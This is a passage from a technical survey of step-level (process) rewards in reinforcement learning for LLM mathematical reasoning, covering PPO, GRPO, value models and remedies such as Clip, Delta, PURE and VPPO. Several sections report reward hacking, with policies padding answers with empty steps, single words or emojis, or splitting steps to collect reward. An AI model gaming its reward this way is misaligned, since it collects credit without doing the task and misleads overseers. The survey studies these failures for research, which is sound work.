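The grader's training loss depends only on the total score for a response, so training doesn't directly check how that total is divided among tokens. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which PRIME builds on, trained such graders on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems. Adding step-level data did not make them better at picking solutions. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents, which act over several turns. It trains the grader on pairs of attempts at the same task and gives one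 reward per action.

A grader model can also write out its reasoning about a step before scoring it. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes the growing popularity of these generative graders, whose written feedback people can inspect and act on. Liu and colleagues report that in some reasoning settings, generative graders pick solutions better than score-only graders built on the same model, but usually take longer. The delay is a problem when PPO has to score every step of every rollout. One way to avoid it is to use the generative grader once, to label training data for a faster grader.

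*PRO-Step* (2026) does this for a system that answers questions by searching documents, with the reasoning model QwQ-32B as the judge. Its research team labelled 50 of the system's runs by hand and agreed with 84% of the judge's step labels. In an audit with other leading models, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning. *PRO-Step* attributes the low agreement on reasoning steps to a subjective criterion, whether a thought added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but they matter most in mathematics.

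Proofs allow more reliable step labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a grader that reads proofs in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) drops the trained grader, on the grounds that a policy can game any learned judge. Instead, a program checks each step against a declared specification, so the method works only where someone can write one.

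### PPO with a score at every step

Most of these comparisons test how well a grader picks among finished solutions. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that it is better to test how well a policy learns from the grader. *Math-Shepherd* included an early version of that test in 2023, using PPO.

They started from two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA2 and Mistral, already fine-tuned on an expanded set of mathematics problems. Their grader, built on Mistral-7B, gave a reward at the end of every step. For comparison, they also ran PPO with a learned outcome reward model, which scored only the whole response, and rejection sampling, which trains on responses selected from eight samples per question. The table gives accuracy when the model always writes its most probable next token.

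| Training | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO, outcome reward | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO, step rewards | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

PPO with step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, but PPO with a single outcome reward had already achieved more than half of that gain. Compared with the outcome reward, step rewards added 2.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH for Mistral, and 2.4 and 0.8 for LLaMA2. The improvement in all four comparisons is some evidence that step rewards help. However, both PPO runs used learned graders, so the results don't show how step scores compare with a verifier that simply checks the answer. The solutions were also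 short, at no more than 512 tokens.

The grader stayed fixed while PPO improved the policy, and it lost its advantage over majority voting. On 500 MATH problems with 256 solutions each, the grader's picks from the original Mistral model's solutions were right 37.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After PPO, the grader's picks were right 41.1% of the time and the majority vote 42.3%. *Math-Shepherd* suggests that the original grader may no longer have been good enough to supervise the stronger model.

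### What a score measures

Human marks and sampled continuations measure different things. A step's score can mean that the step is correct, that the policy is likely to succeed from that point, or that the step raised the chance of success. This invented solution is for a problem that the policy solves half the time.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the right substitution | Yes | 0.9 | +0.4 |
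| 2. Writes the same equation again | Yes | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3. Drops a minus sign | No | 0.2 | −0.7 |
| 4. Simplifies the wrong equation correctly | Debatable | 0.2 | 0 |

Steps 1 and 2 are both correct and leave the policy equally likely to solve the problem, but only step 1 made progress. Lambert notes that correctness labels do not necessarily show whether the model is on the right path. Cui and colleagues note that a wrong step may also help by ruling out an approach.

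Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for the option in the last column. They write that a policy may need trivial, repeated or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer, so grading steps for correctness can penalise useful exploration. Grading them by the chance of success mixes the quality of a step with the quality of everything before it. In their example, a search can keep only a few unfinished solutions. If it keeps those with the highest chance of success, it can retain one whose latest step lowered that chance by 0.05 and discard another whose latest step raised it by 0.20, because the first started from a better position.

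### Why adding up the scores goes wrong

PPO maximises the total reward, so the sum of the step scores matters as much as any single one. Suppose the grader scores each step by the chance of success. The solution in the table then earns

$$0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2$$

although its answer is wrong. A correct solution in two steps, each scored 0.95, earns 1.9. A reward of 1 from a verifier would lift the correct solution to 2.9 and restore the right order, but five more useless steps at 0.2 each would bring the wrong one to 3.2. Any positive score makes another step worth writing. The value model can't fix this, because at the moment when the policy could stop, carrying on really does bring in more reward.

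Adding up step rewards can teach a model to collect reward repeatedly without making progress, a problem that predates language models. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a remedy for language models that uses the lowest step score instead of the sum. An older remedy rewards only changes in the score.

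Write $\Phi_k$ for the score after step $k$ and $\Phi_0$ for the score of the bare problem, here 0.5. The reward for step $k$ becomes $\Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1}$, and over $K$ steps the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} (\Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1}) = \Phi_K - \Phi_0$$

The wrong solution now receives a total reward of $0.4 + 0 - 0.7 + 0 = -0.3$, which is $0.2 - 0.5$. Another hundred steps that leave the score at 0.2 would not change this total.

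### The link to potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general theory. Adding rewards to guide a learner is known as reward shaping. They proved that shaping never changes which policy is best if the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, can be any function of the state. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards without this form. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is safe without further assumptions about the task.

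For a language model, $\Phi(s_t)$ can be the grader's latest score, constant within a step and changing at its end. The usual convention sets the potential to zero once the response is complete, so that the last step also pays back whatever score remains. With no discounting and a reward $R$ for the final answer, the rewards from token $t$ onwards then add up to

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \big[r_k + \Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = R - \Phi(s_t)$$

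leaving the KL penalty aside. This is the same cancellation that reduced GAE with $\lambda = 1$ to $R - V(s_t)$, with the grader's score in the place of the value prediction. In the example $R$ is 0, so the four steps receive −0.5, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.2. PPO would compute exactly these advantages without any grader if its value model predicted 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2.

A term like $\Phi(s_t)$ is a baseline: it depends on the text so far but not on the token that comes next. Baselines have no effect on the average update. The policy gradient multiplies each token's advantage by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, and averaging the baseline's share over all possible next tokens gives

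$$\Phi(s_t) \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = \Phi(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1 and a constant has no gradient. With $\lambda = 1$, then, a grader that pays for changes in its score leaves the expected update exactly where the outcome reward alone would have put it. It can only make the update less noisy, which is also what a value model does. The result is exact at the first update of a round, before clipping has any effect and if nothing has rescaled the advantages.

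If PPO has a value model as well, the two share the work. The value model trains on the new rewards, so it learns to predict the expected outcome minus $\Phi$, and PPO subtracts the sum of the two. For any $\lambda$, the residual is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \big[V(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\big]$$

which is what PPO would compute with a single value model equal to $V + \Phi$. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves a closely related result for simpler learners. Giving them shaping rewards has the same effect throughout learning as starting them from value estimates that already include the potential. Schulman and colleagues make the connection from the other side. They show that GAE is itself a form of shaping, with the value model as the potential and $\gamma\lambda$ as the discount.

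Such a grader can still help when $\lambda$ is below 1, provided it judges the steps better than the value model does. For example, it can correct a value model that misses the dropped minus sign. With $\lambda = 0$ and a value model that contributes nothing, the four steps receive +0.4, 0, −0.7 and −0.2, so the mistaken step gets the largest penalty.

### Two ways to change the update

PRIME's token rewards are also changes in a running score, since each one adds to the total so far. But PRIME does not set the potential to zero at the end. Without discounting, and before it subtracts the averages of other responses, a token's return is

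$$R + v(y) - v(s_t)$$

where $v(s_t)$ is the running total before the token. The last term is a baseline. The middle one is not, because it is a learned verdict on the complete response, and it gives the policy a second outcome reward.

Cui and colleagues tested the same kind of grader in two roles. As a replacement for the value model, it gave each token the advantage $R - v(s_t)$. As a source of rewards, it gave $R + v(y) - v(s_t)$ and did much better. They concluded that process reward models work better than value models. But the two formulas differ only by $v(y)$, the grader's score for the whole response, which is the same for every token. The experiment therefore shows that adding this overall score helped, but not that finer credit for individual tokens did.

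Setlur and colleagues change the update more deliberately. They measure progress by the success rate of a different model, the prover, because the policy's own progress is already what a policy gradient computes from the outcome reward. Changing the prover would not be enough by itself. After the last step the prover's chance of success is simply $R$, so the progress from any point onwards adds up to $R$ minus a baseline, whoever the prover is. Their formula escapes the cancellation by crediting a step with its own progress alone and leaving out that of later steps:

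$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha\, A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the policy's chance of success after step $a$, $A^\mu$ is the change in the prover's chance, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

The prover has to be good enough to succeed sometimes and weak enough to fail after a bad step. One candidate is the policy with $K$ attempts at each problem, which succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$, where $Q^\pi$ is the policy's chance of success in one attempt. With four attempts, a step that raises $Q^\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the prover's chance from 0.19 to 0.34, so the signal is three times as large. With 32 attempts, a step that raises $Q^\pi$ from 0.3 to 0.5 gives almost no signal, because the prover is almost certain to succeed before and after it. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded policies based on a strong prover's chance of success, the policies learned only to rephrase the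 question, since the prover could solve the problem from there anyway.

In one study, graders were trained to predict a prover's progress, and their scores were used as rewards for Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters solving MATH problems. These models ended more than 7 points more accurate than models trained with an outcome reward alone, and they reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both model sizes. The study used REINFORCE with a value model as its baseline, not PPO, so the gain is evidence for using progress as a reward but little evidence of how well PPO would work with that reward.

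## What training on step rewards has achieved and where it fails

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a verifier that checks only the answer will still reward it. This is a problem for anyone overseeing the model, who may want to read the reasoning before trusting the answer. A flawed method that worked once may also fail on the next problem. Step rewards can give credit for sound reasoning as well as for right answers.

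### Right answers from bad reasoning

To estimate how common the problem is, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had Anthropic's model Claude check 2,000 samples from the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the responses with correct final answers. In one example, the task is to find a counterfeit among coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution starts by weighing the first two against the last two, which would not balance even if all four were genuine. The rest of the reasoning is therefore unsupported, but the final answer of two weighings is correct.

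Suppose a policy reasons validly with probability $\alpha$, and flawed reasoning still reaches the right answer with probability $\epsilon$. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the average outcome reward is

$$\alpha + \epsilon(1-\alpha)$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the average reward is 0.72, and a sixth of it comes from flawed solutions, which training then reinforces. The average reward still rises with $\alpha$, so outcome training favours valid reasoning, but less strongly than it would if flawed solutions were never rewarded.

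*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) summarises an early comparison by Uesato and colleagues (2022) on mathematical word problems. Training on final answers alone needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while supervising the steps greatly reduced reasoning errors. However, grading visible reasoning may make it less informative to overseers, because a model can learn to write whatever scores well.

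Later results give the oversight motive only modest support. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and had Claude check its correct responses to test problems. Claude found flaws in 8% of them, and in 6% when training also used a step grader to select responses. Outcome rewards alone seem to have removed most of the flawed reasoning, although the problems checked before and after training may not be comparable.

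Palandye and colleagues also used GRPO, with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K. A program, rather than a grader model, compared the calculations in each response with those in a reference solution. The reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for responses much longer than the reference. The model reached 63.7% accuracy with this reward and 53.8% with a reward for the final answer alone. But on 45 test questions, only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% with the final-answer reward. When the reward was weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the final answer, 60% of solutions were well formed and accuracy was 61.1%.

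Forty-five questions is a small sample, but the result suggests that matching the expected steps doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The program gave each response a single number, so the gain in accuracy probably came from partial credit for wrong answers, and it is weak evidence about the effect of assigning credit to particular steps.

### How PPO learned to write nonsense

The clearest failure comes from a PPO experiment by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024). In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems. A verifier rewarded correct answers, and a grader added a score between 0 and 1 at the end of every step. They made the grader's training labels by sampling, as in *Math-Shepherd*.

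With the verifier alone, PPO raised accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and then fell further. The responses filled with short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and later with steps of a single word or an emoji. This is reward hacking, in which the policy collects reward without doing the task.

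One response, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, shows how this worked. It opened with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which contained no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps consisted of an emoji or the word "nothing" and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The grader had correctly rated these later steps as poor, but even low scores added to the total, which reached 146. Six empty steps with scores above 0.9 added more to the total than a correct answer, which earned 5 in the main experiments.

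*Math-Shepherd* had reported gains from PPO with step rewards, without such a collapse. Its solutions could not exceed 512 tokens, which may have left too little room for padding to raise the reward.

A better grader would help with the empty steps that scored 0.98, but probably not for long. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so a grader is trained on almost none of them, and PPO keeps moving the policy towards responses unlike those it was trained on. For those responses, even small changes in wording can shift the score considerably.

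### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies that change the scores before PPO uses them. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $c_k$ and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r_k = \min(c_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

A good step now earns nothing and a bad one costs something, so padding can't raise the total.

Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The second-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets no score from the grader because the verifier scores it. The rewards from step $k$ onwards therefore add up to that step's score, $c_k$, plus the verifier's reward. The total for a whole response is the first step's score plus the reward for the answer, however long the response is.

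The invented solution from the discussion of summed scores shows the effect. It drops a minus sign in step 3, so its answer is wrong and the verifier gives it no reward. The table lists the reward from each step onwards, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Step | Grader's score | Raw scores | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
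| 3 (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Clip alone also penalises the two good steps for what follows them, whereas applying Delta after Clip penalises only the wrong step.

Delta changes which steps PPO reinforces, because each step's return is the final reward plus a score for the step itself. Potential-based shaping also rewards differences between scores, but there a step's return is the final reward minus a score for the text before that step, which serves only as a baseline.

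Delta on its own leaves a small incentive to continue, because every step except the last keeps its positive score. Applying Clip first removes that incentive, because no score is then above zero. On MATH, combining the two did best when the model always wrote its most probable next token, but Clip alone did slightly better on randomly sampled responses (see the table).

| Reward used with PPO | Most probable | Sampled |
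|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Verifier only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Verifier and learned outcome score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Verifier and raw step scores, first epoch | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Verifier and normalised step scores, second epoch | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| Verifier and normalised step scores, fifth epoch | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| Verifier and Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Verifier and Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
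| Verifier, Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Both remedies prevented the collapse, whereas normalising the step scores only delayed it. The combination beat the verifier alone by only 0.9 points for the most probable response and 1.2 for sampled ones. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Adding the treated scores improved on the verifier alone for every model and measure except the most probable responses of Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct. A learned outcome score added nothing, presumably because the verifier already supplied the same information more accurately.

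### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute the failure of training on step rewards to adding up the step scores. When people use a grader to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest step score. Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the scores instead, so it optimises something different from what the grader does well. Their method, PURE, trains the model to maximise the lowest score.

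If step $w$ has the lowest score, every step up to and including $w$ receives that score as its return, and every later step receives zero. The earlier steps share the blame because they led to the worst one. To get this result from ordinary training code, PURE multiplies each score by a weight:

$$r_k^* = \frac{\exp(-c_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-c_j/T)}\; c_k$$

PURE's step scores can be negative, unlike those in Gao's experiment. PURE gives lower scores larger weights. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its whole score and the others drop to zero, so the weighted scores sum to the minimum. In this limit, scores of 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1 give returns of −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and 0.

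In one real training example, the response had three steps of preliminary thinking and six solution steps, some of them wrong. Without baselines, summing the step rewards gave the thinking steps advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and gave all six solution steps negative advantages. A policy trained this way learns to produce preliminary thinking without solving the problem. Taking the minimum instead, with a temperature of 1, gave all nine steps advantages between −0.05 and −0.32, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

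PURE uses PPO's clipped loss but has no value model. It computes advantages as RLOO does, by comparing each response with the others to the same prompt, so it is neither standard PPO nor GRPO. Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using a grader trained on the human labels in PRM800K to score each step. With step scores alone, PURE performed about as well as training on verifier rewards, in 30% as many training steps. The version that summed the step scores collapsed at the start of training. The best model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on step scores with 10% verifier rewards added, averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks.

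Taking the minimum did not end reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues also saw policies put everything into a single step, or write no steps at all. Some runs collapsed within five updates because the verifier had mistakenly accepted long, repetitive responses as correct.

DeepSeek, by contrast, had trained R1 mainly against verifiers. Cheng and colleagues note that the R1 paper listed process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt, and they cite the paper on the risk that a policy will hack rewards produced by a neural network. PURE's results suggest that part of that failure comes from how the scores are combined.

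### Why blending the scores into the reward fails

Another common approach is to average a response's step scores and blend the average with the verifier's result. The average can't grow without limit, but easy steps can still raise it. For example, a solution with two steps scoring 0.9 and 0.3 averages 0.6. Adding four trivial steps that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.83 without changing the mathematics.

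Two GRPO studies, one by Ye and colleagues and the other by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Save the Good Prefix*), found that this blend did worse than the verifier alone. The second study trained newer Qwen models. Both mainly used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the grader, and both also proposed a different way to use its scores. The studies used different benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

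| Model in training | Study | GRPO, verifier only | GRPO, blended reward | GRPO, proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Ye and colleagues | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ye and colleagues | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Ye and colleagues | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | *Save the Good Prefix* | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | *Save the Good Prefix* | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
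| Qwen3-4B | *Save the Good Prefix* | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

The blended reward came last for all six models. Ye and colleagues again saw signs of reward hacking: responses grew longer and more repetitive, and the policy's choices lost almost all their variety.

The paper's own method, PROF, uses the step scores to select responses for training, not as part of the reward. The policy generates more responses than GRPO will use, and a program selects as even a mix of right and wrong ones as it can. It keeps the right responses with the highest average step scores and, in the version shown in the table, chooses the wrong ones at random. Another version, which also uses the grader to choose the wrong ones, did better on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 51.7%, but fell below plain GRPO on LLaMA, at 22.7%.

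The filter is rather weak. When it discarded half of the responses with correct answers, it removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning, compared with about 50% if half had been discarded at random. Even so, using the grader as a filter helped more than using it as a source of reward, and a weaker grader with 1.5 billion parameters worked nearly as well.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

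*Save the Good Prefix* uses the grader only to find the first wrong step, the task that benchmarks such as *ProcessBench* measure. Its method, VPPO, modifies GRPO despite its name. In a wrong response, the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the error. Tokens before the error get a value of 0.5, and the rest of that response gets 0. Every token of a correct response gets 1. VPPO then subtracts the group's average.

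Suppose one of four responses is correct and each of the others goes wrong a third of the way through. The average reward is 0.375, so tokens in the correct response get an advantage of 0.625. In the other three, tokens before the error get 0.125 and those from the error onwards get −0.375. If all four responses fail this way, tokens before the error get 0.33 and the rest get −0.17, whereas plain GRPO would get no training signal from the group.

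One reason to save these openings is that 88% of 3,000 wrong responses from training began with at least one correct step, and the good opening made up 34% of the response on average. In another test, the policy failed 32 times on each of eight recent competition problems but solved them when it continued from one of its own good openings. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems because each problem had up to 32 openings with 32 continuations each, or as many as 1,024 further attempts.

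The first version of VPPO also led to reward hacking. The program recognised steps by the label "Step" and a number, so the policy learned to cut its work into many small labelled steps. Splitting a long step that contained an error put the correct part before the error, where it earned reward. The revised version of VPPO gives no reward to the end of each correct opening, over a stretch as long as the prompt. This version improved on GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points. When each model had 128 attempts at every AIME competition problem, the share it solved at least once rose by 2.5 to 6.6 points. Grading made each training step only about 10% slower.

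### Comparing wrong answers with one another

A confident, well-organised solution can earn high step scores and still be wrong. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a maximisation problem in four variables. The model's solution treated all four as equal and reached 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The grader gave the solution a score of 0.736.

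PROGRS adds step-reward scores to GRPO's advantages, but first centres the wrong responses' scores by subtracting their average for each prompt. In one example, the wrong responses averaged 0.643, so centring reduced one wrong solution's bonus to 0.093. The wrong responses' bonuses now sum to zero, so these responses gain or lose only relative to one another. Correct responses keep their full scores.

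One experiment compared PROGRS with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that used only the verifier, by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems. PROGRS scored 74.9% on 500 MATH problems with eight responses per prompt, while DAPO scored 69.7% with sixteen. On problems from the AMC, an American school competition, PROGRS scored 59.0% and DAPO scored 52.0%. These scores are averages over ten random seeds, more than most of this research uses.

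The paper argues that centring leaves the expected update unchanged and only makes it less noisy. That would be true if the program subtracted the same number from every response, but it subtracts only from the wrong ones. For that group alone, the gradients don't average to zero:

$$\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta P(\text{wrong})$$

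Centring removes a push towards wrong answers. Correct responses keep their scores, so the push towards right answers remains and in effect gives an extra reward for being right. Some of the gain may come from this extra reward rather than from any information the grader provides about individual steps.

### When every attempt fails

When every response in a group is wrong, GRPO can learn nothing from the verifier, so a grader's step scores can help most and do the least harm there. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, used step scores only for such groups and relied on the verifier for all other updates. They compared seven graders under this rule.

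Their own grader, RSP, tracks the probability $p$ that the reasoning so far contains no uncorrected error. For each step it estimates $a$, the chance that the step breaks valid reasoning, and $b$, the chance that it repairs invalid reasoning. The new probability is

$$p' = p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b$$

If $p$ is 0.9, a step with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$ lowers the probability to 0.19. If the next step has $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.7$, it raises the probability to 0.75.

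The next table compares two uses of each grader: picking the best of several finished solutions and training a policy with GRPO. The first column averages results across the six models that wrote the solutions, and the second averages results across six benchmarks.

| Grader | Accuracy of picked solutions | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 63.0% |
| Human step labels only | 69.1% | 59.0% |
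| Human labels and the grader's own confident guesses | 66.1% | 61.8% |
| CRM, which models the first error, with final results added | 73.4% | 61.1% |
| Final results only | 73.9% | 62.9% |
| Human labels, with final results at the last step | 73.6% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, with many more step labels | 74.1% | 63.3% |
| RSP | 74.4% | 65.4% |

All seven graders picked solutions better than chance, but training with four of them gave worse results than plain GRPO, and two others improved on it by at most 0.3 points. The grader trained only on human step labels left the policy at 59.0%, below the 59.2% it had before training. Only RSP clearly helped. When RSP could not recognise repairs, the policy trained with it reached 63.2%, about the same as GRPO with no grader.

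Even RSP's gain comes entirely from one benchmark. On AIME problems, RSP scored 38.9% and GRPO scored 23.3%. On the other five benchmarks, GRPO averaged 70.9% and RSP 70.7%. AIME problems are hard, and the grader acts only when every attempt has failed, so RSP may be expected to help most there. But AIME is also a small set of problems, so chance affects its scores more.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, also used GRPO. They trained three Qwen models, of 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, on two tasks that involved long chains of equations or logical rules. About half of the questions had no answer, and the model was supposed to recognise this. They split responses into steps by sentences, line breaks or explicit tags, and took step rewards from a language-model judge, checks of intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty.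 They also tried rewarding the reasoning and the final answer separately. None of these methods worked on either task with any of the models. The paper gives no figures for these attempts, so it is impossible to tell how close any of them came.

On the equation problems, plain GRPO taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which was right for exactly half of the questions. Adding a correct reference solution to every group of responses raised accuracy to between 61% and 99%, depending on the model. This suggests that the models needed a correct example more than they needed more detailed feedback on their mistakes.

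### What the successful methods share

Most of the methods that worked prevent the policy from earning reward just by writing more steps. Clip gives good steps zero reward, Delta cancels the scores of later steps, and PURE counts only the worst step's score. VPPO improved when it stopped rewarding the last part of each good opening, where extra steps had earned more reward.

The later methods also give the verifier's verdict priority over step scores. PROF uses step scores to choose among correct responses, and PROGRS uses them to rank incorrect ones. VPPO rewards a good opening half as much as a correct solution. These tasks are easier for the grader because it only has to rank similar responses or find an error, and its scores don't need a fixed meaning. PURE shows that training can succeed without a verifier, though its best model used one.

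Using the grader only on groups in which every attempt fails is a less reliable safeguard, since most of Gan and colleagues' graders did not help even then. The grader's quality still matters, and its skill at picking finished solutions is a poor guide to that quality.

Among these studies, only Gao and colleagues used PPO with a value model, and they gained about one point over the verifier. The other successful studies used GRPO, except PURE, which used RLOO advantages. PPO could use VPPO's or PURE's token rewards directly. Centring scores among wrong answers requires several responses per prompt, and Gao and colleagues already sampled eight with PPO.

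## The value model: why it fails on long reasoning and how it was repaired

When a verifier scores only the final answer, the accuracy of PPO's credit for individual steps depends on the value model's predictions. On long solutions, poor predictions can leave the policy weaker than it was before training. By the time researchers at ByteDance explained this failure in 2025, GRPO had already succeeded without a value model. Researchers returned to value models in 2026, mainly for training agents.

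### Measuring the predictions

In 2024 Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the accuracy of a value model's predictions while training a 7-billion-parameter language model on MATH problems with PPO. To estimate the true chance of success after each step, they had the policy finish the solution 256 times and calculated the fraction of correct answers. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 0.05 of that fraction. The value model's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% over training, while VinePPO's estimates, each based on nine completions, were accurate 70 to 90% of the time throughout.

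The value model's errors grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised early steps, which resemble the training data, and generalised poorly to later steps, which vary more.

A second test compared five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the value model predicted the highest value for the best one. For most of training, it did so about one time in five, the rate expected from random guessing.

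The usual health check had shown nothing wrong. That check is explained variance, which compares the predictions $V$ with the rewards $R$ that the responses actually received:

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that always predicts the average. PPO's value model scored between 0.7 and 0.9, but it could have done so just by recognising easy problems. Suppose the policy solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A value model that predicts 0.95 or 0.05 from the prompt, and keeps that prediction throughout the response, has an explained variance of 0.81 even though it gives no information about any step.

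The training loss has the same weakness. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a value model can reduce its loss by predicting how hard the prompt is, even if it gives right and wrong responses the same value.

### Why the responses got shorter

Those solutions were fairly short. In March 2025, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance found a more serious failure when they trained Qwen2.5-32B to write long solutions to AIME problems. A verifier scored only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. With ordinary PPO, accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the responses became much shorter.

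The verifier did not reward responses for being short, so the cause had to be in the advantages. Yuan and colleagues plotted them against token position and found that earlier tokens had more inflated advantages. They traced this to the common shortcut of starting the value model as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, and it tends to give unfinished text a low score that rises as the text nears its end. A value model should predict the final reward from every point in a response, so its predictions should stay level on average.

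If predictions rise steadily, the difference $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ is positive at almost every token, regardless of which token was chosen, and GAE adds up these false gains.

Bai and colleagues derive how such errors affect the update. If $e_t$ is the value model's error before token $t$, and rewards are not discounted, the resulting error in the token's advantage is

$$-e_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{j=t+1}^{T} \lambda^{\,j-t-1}\, e_j$$

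The first term is a baseline, so it cancels out on average. The sum is a weighted average of the errors at later positions, which depend on the token the policy has just written. A value model that overrates text that looks nearly finished will therefore give extra credit to tokens that lead towards an ending, and less credit to tokens that open another line of reasoning. This probably explains why the responses shrank. With $\lambda = 1$ the sum disappears, but Yuan and colleagues used the common default of 0.95.

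### How the final reward fades

On long responses, the default also shrinks the final reward with each token back from the end, just as it shrinks a step score. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *VAPO* that $0.95^{100}$ is about 0.006, so a token 100 places before the end directly receives about 0.6% of the final reward. At 200 places it receives less than 0.004%, and solutions to AIME problems run to thousands of tokens.

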